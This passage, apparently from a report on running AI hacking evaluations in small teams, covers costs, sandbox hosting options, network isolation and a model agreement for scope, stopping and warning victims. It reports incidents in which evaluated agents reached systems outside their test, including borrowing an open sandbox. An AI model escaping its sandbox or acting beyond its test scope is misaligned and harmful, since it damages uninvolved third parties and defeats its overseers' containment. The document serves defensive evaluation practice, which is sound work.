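| 500 runs and a ten-run pilot | 80 cents per run | $408 | $408 |
| Monitor, two passes over 500 transcripts | 10 cents per pass | $100 | $100 |
| Machine for the harness and containers, 100 hours | $1 per hour | $100 | None |
| Small machine for the harness only, 100 hours | 10 cents per hour | None | $10 |
| Managed sandboxes, about 250 hours | 20 cents per hour | None | $50 |
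| Logs and disk copies | Flat | $20 | $20 |
| Total per month | | $628 | $588 |

On the group's own machine, the extra safety measures (the monitor, the logs and the pilot) cost only about $130 a month. If a day of work costs $400, staff time costs $5,000 for the first batch and $1,600 for each later one. A grant that covers computing but not salaries would therefore cover only the smaller expense.

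The group can manage this for coding tasks, but someone has to watch hacking tests throughout. Covering the 48 to 72 hours that Irregular's customers typically allow takes six to nine eight-hour shifts, even with one person on duty at a time, and half of a four-person group would be working nights. A small team can meet most of the written practices for such tests but would struggle to do so at commercial speed.

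### What a hosted service takes over

PyPI's *Inspect Sandboxes* describes a package that lets Inspect create its sandboxes on two managed services, Daytona and Modal, both of which require an account. A team could also use the platform of a partner, such as a larger evaluator or a university.

| Responsibility | Own rented machine | Managed service | Partner's platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating the host | The group | The service | The partner |
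| Strength of isolation | The group chooses | The service decides; the group has to ask | The partner offers levels; the group picks one |
| Network rules | The group | The group, through the service's settings | Shared, and easy to misunderstand |
| Secrets in images, scope, sound tasks | The group | The group | The group |
| Reading transcripts, warning victims | The group | The group | The group, unless an agreement assigns them to the partner |
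| Price | About $630 a month | About $590 a month | Negotiable |

A managed service would save the group perhaps a day of setting up and updating its machine. The group would lose some of that time adapting its tasks, especially the five that need a database container. The harness would need a new key and an outside connection to reach the service, so the group would have to add the service's address to its firewall and tripwires. Some services allow outbound connections unless the customer switches them off, so the group would run the same connection test as on its own machine.

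The service can't correct a customer's bad decision, as the open sandbox on Modal that OpenAI's agents borrowed in July made clear.

METR's documentation for Hawk is unusually clear about what users are still responsible for. According to METR, isolation "bounds where the agent can go, not what it does". Users should start with one small run and check what the sandbox can reach. If they leave a needed site off the list of allowed sites, Hawk reports no error, and the connection fails inside the run, where it could look like a failure by the model. Hawk can also block web searches that run on the model developer's servers, but only if the platform's operator has turned that restriction on. A small team could install Hawk itself, since it is open source, but would then become the operator.

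The group should keep its own machine for this benchmark, because the price difference is trivial and the group has already done most of the work. A team that is starting from nothing, or that isn't trusted to keep a server updated, would do better with a managed service.

### Writing down who closes the network

A well-funded partner can still leave a connection open. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular raised $80 million in September 2025 at a valuation of $450 million. Anthropic said in July that it ran the evaluations on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive systems or customer data. That separation protected Anthropic, but protection for outsiders depended on a network setting that the two companies understood differently.

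Hurel and colleagues assign every technical control to the developer and nearly all other controls to the developer and evaluator jointly. They assign none to the evaluator alone, and their table has no column for a separate host. Joint responsibility is reasonable for a contract clause but risky for a network setting, because each side can assume the other has checked it. An agreement should name one party to do each job and another to check it.

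Irregular now plans to document each challenge's set-up and assumptions together with its customers. This would help, but both parties can write down the same wrong assumptions, so the agreement should require a measurement to check them.

The agreement also has to cover the host's other customers. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular attributes the breaches at Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to one issue and told all four companies in late July. The companies disclosed separately, and Google was the last to do so, in September. On 7 August, Irregular declined to say whether it had other affected clients, according to Martin (2026) in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, although by Constantin's account it had already told Google. A contract should let the host publish how many customers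 are affected without naming them.

For a small evaluator that uses someone else's environment, the core of an agreement could read:

The host lists every outside network address the sandbox can reach. Before each batch, the evaluator tests the list from inside the sandbox and sends the output to the host and the developer. No run starts until both confirm the output. Any change to the environment requires a new test.

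PROMPT. The evaluator writes the scope. The developer checks it against
the test output.

STOPPING. Any party may stop the runs at once, without giving proof.
Restarting requires the agreement of all three.

Whoever finds an out-of-scope action notifies the other two parties within four hours. The host warns every other customer of the same environment within 24 hours and may publish how many it has warned.

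VICTIMS. The evaluator warns victims the same day. It needs nobody's
permission. If it can't reach them, the developer helps.

RECORDS. Each party keeps its logs for 12 months, then deletes them.
```

The deadlines are examples. The last clause is a compromise between keeping transcripts for later searches and protecting the developer's secrets. To protect those secrets, Hurel and colleagues recommend that contracts require evaluators to destroy data.

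The agreement should also cover who pays if a victim claims damages. Martin noted in August that significant questions about legal liability were still unanswered. A four-person group can't pay a large claim, so it should ask the developer or host to cover losses caused by their part of the set-up, and check what its own insurance excludes.

### Who gets shut out

Strict requirements could leave the testing of powerful models to a few large organizations. Hurel and colleagues cite a warning by Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson that overly strict access policies could "centralise power and stifle critical research". Developers work under commercial pressure and can miss faults in their own models, so they need outsiders who look for different things. Outsiders with too little access may also draw the wrong conclusions. Casper and others, also cited by Hurel and colleagues, argue that testers who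 see only a model's outputs can misidentify what caused them.

In September 2026, leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research welcomes this commitment but warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers give little weight to their findings.

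The argument for strict requirements is that they protect people outside the test, who signed no agreement and gain nothing directly from the result. Anthropic argues that its partners need special rules because they run models with reduced safeguards many thousands of times, on tests that reward persistence. Irregular adds that most security systems protect the organization that installs them, and that few tools protect third parties from an automated insider that can hack. On this view, an evaluator's good intentions and small budget don't reduce the harm to a company whose database its agent enters.

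Both arguments are sound, but the first is mostly about how much of the model an evaluator can see, while the second is mostly about how much of the outside world the agent can reach. A developer could let a small team inspect a model's internals while the agent works in a sealed sandbox, without increasing the risk to outsiders.

A closed network, a connection test and a written scope take the group a few days. The controls that protect a developer's secrets, such as staff screening and a formal security assessment before access, are much harder for four people to arrange, and they are the likely reason if requirements shut out small evaluators. Developers should therefore require the first set of every evaluator and scale the second to what each evaluator receives. The group has only an ordinary API key, so screening its staff would protect almost nothing.

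Most small teams still cannot meet any responsible rule for hacking tests with live internet access and no cyber classifiers. Working inside a developer's own environment could solve this, because the developer then supplies the sandbox and the overnight staff. But the developer also chooses who may enter and controls the records, which is a poor arrangement for an evaluator whose value lies in its independence. An outside host shared by several small evaluators would avoid that dependence, provided each evaluator still tested the network itself.
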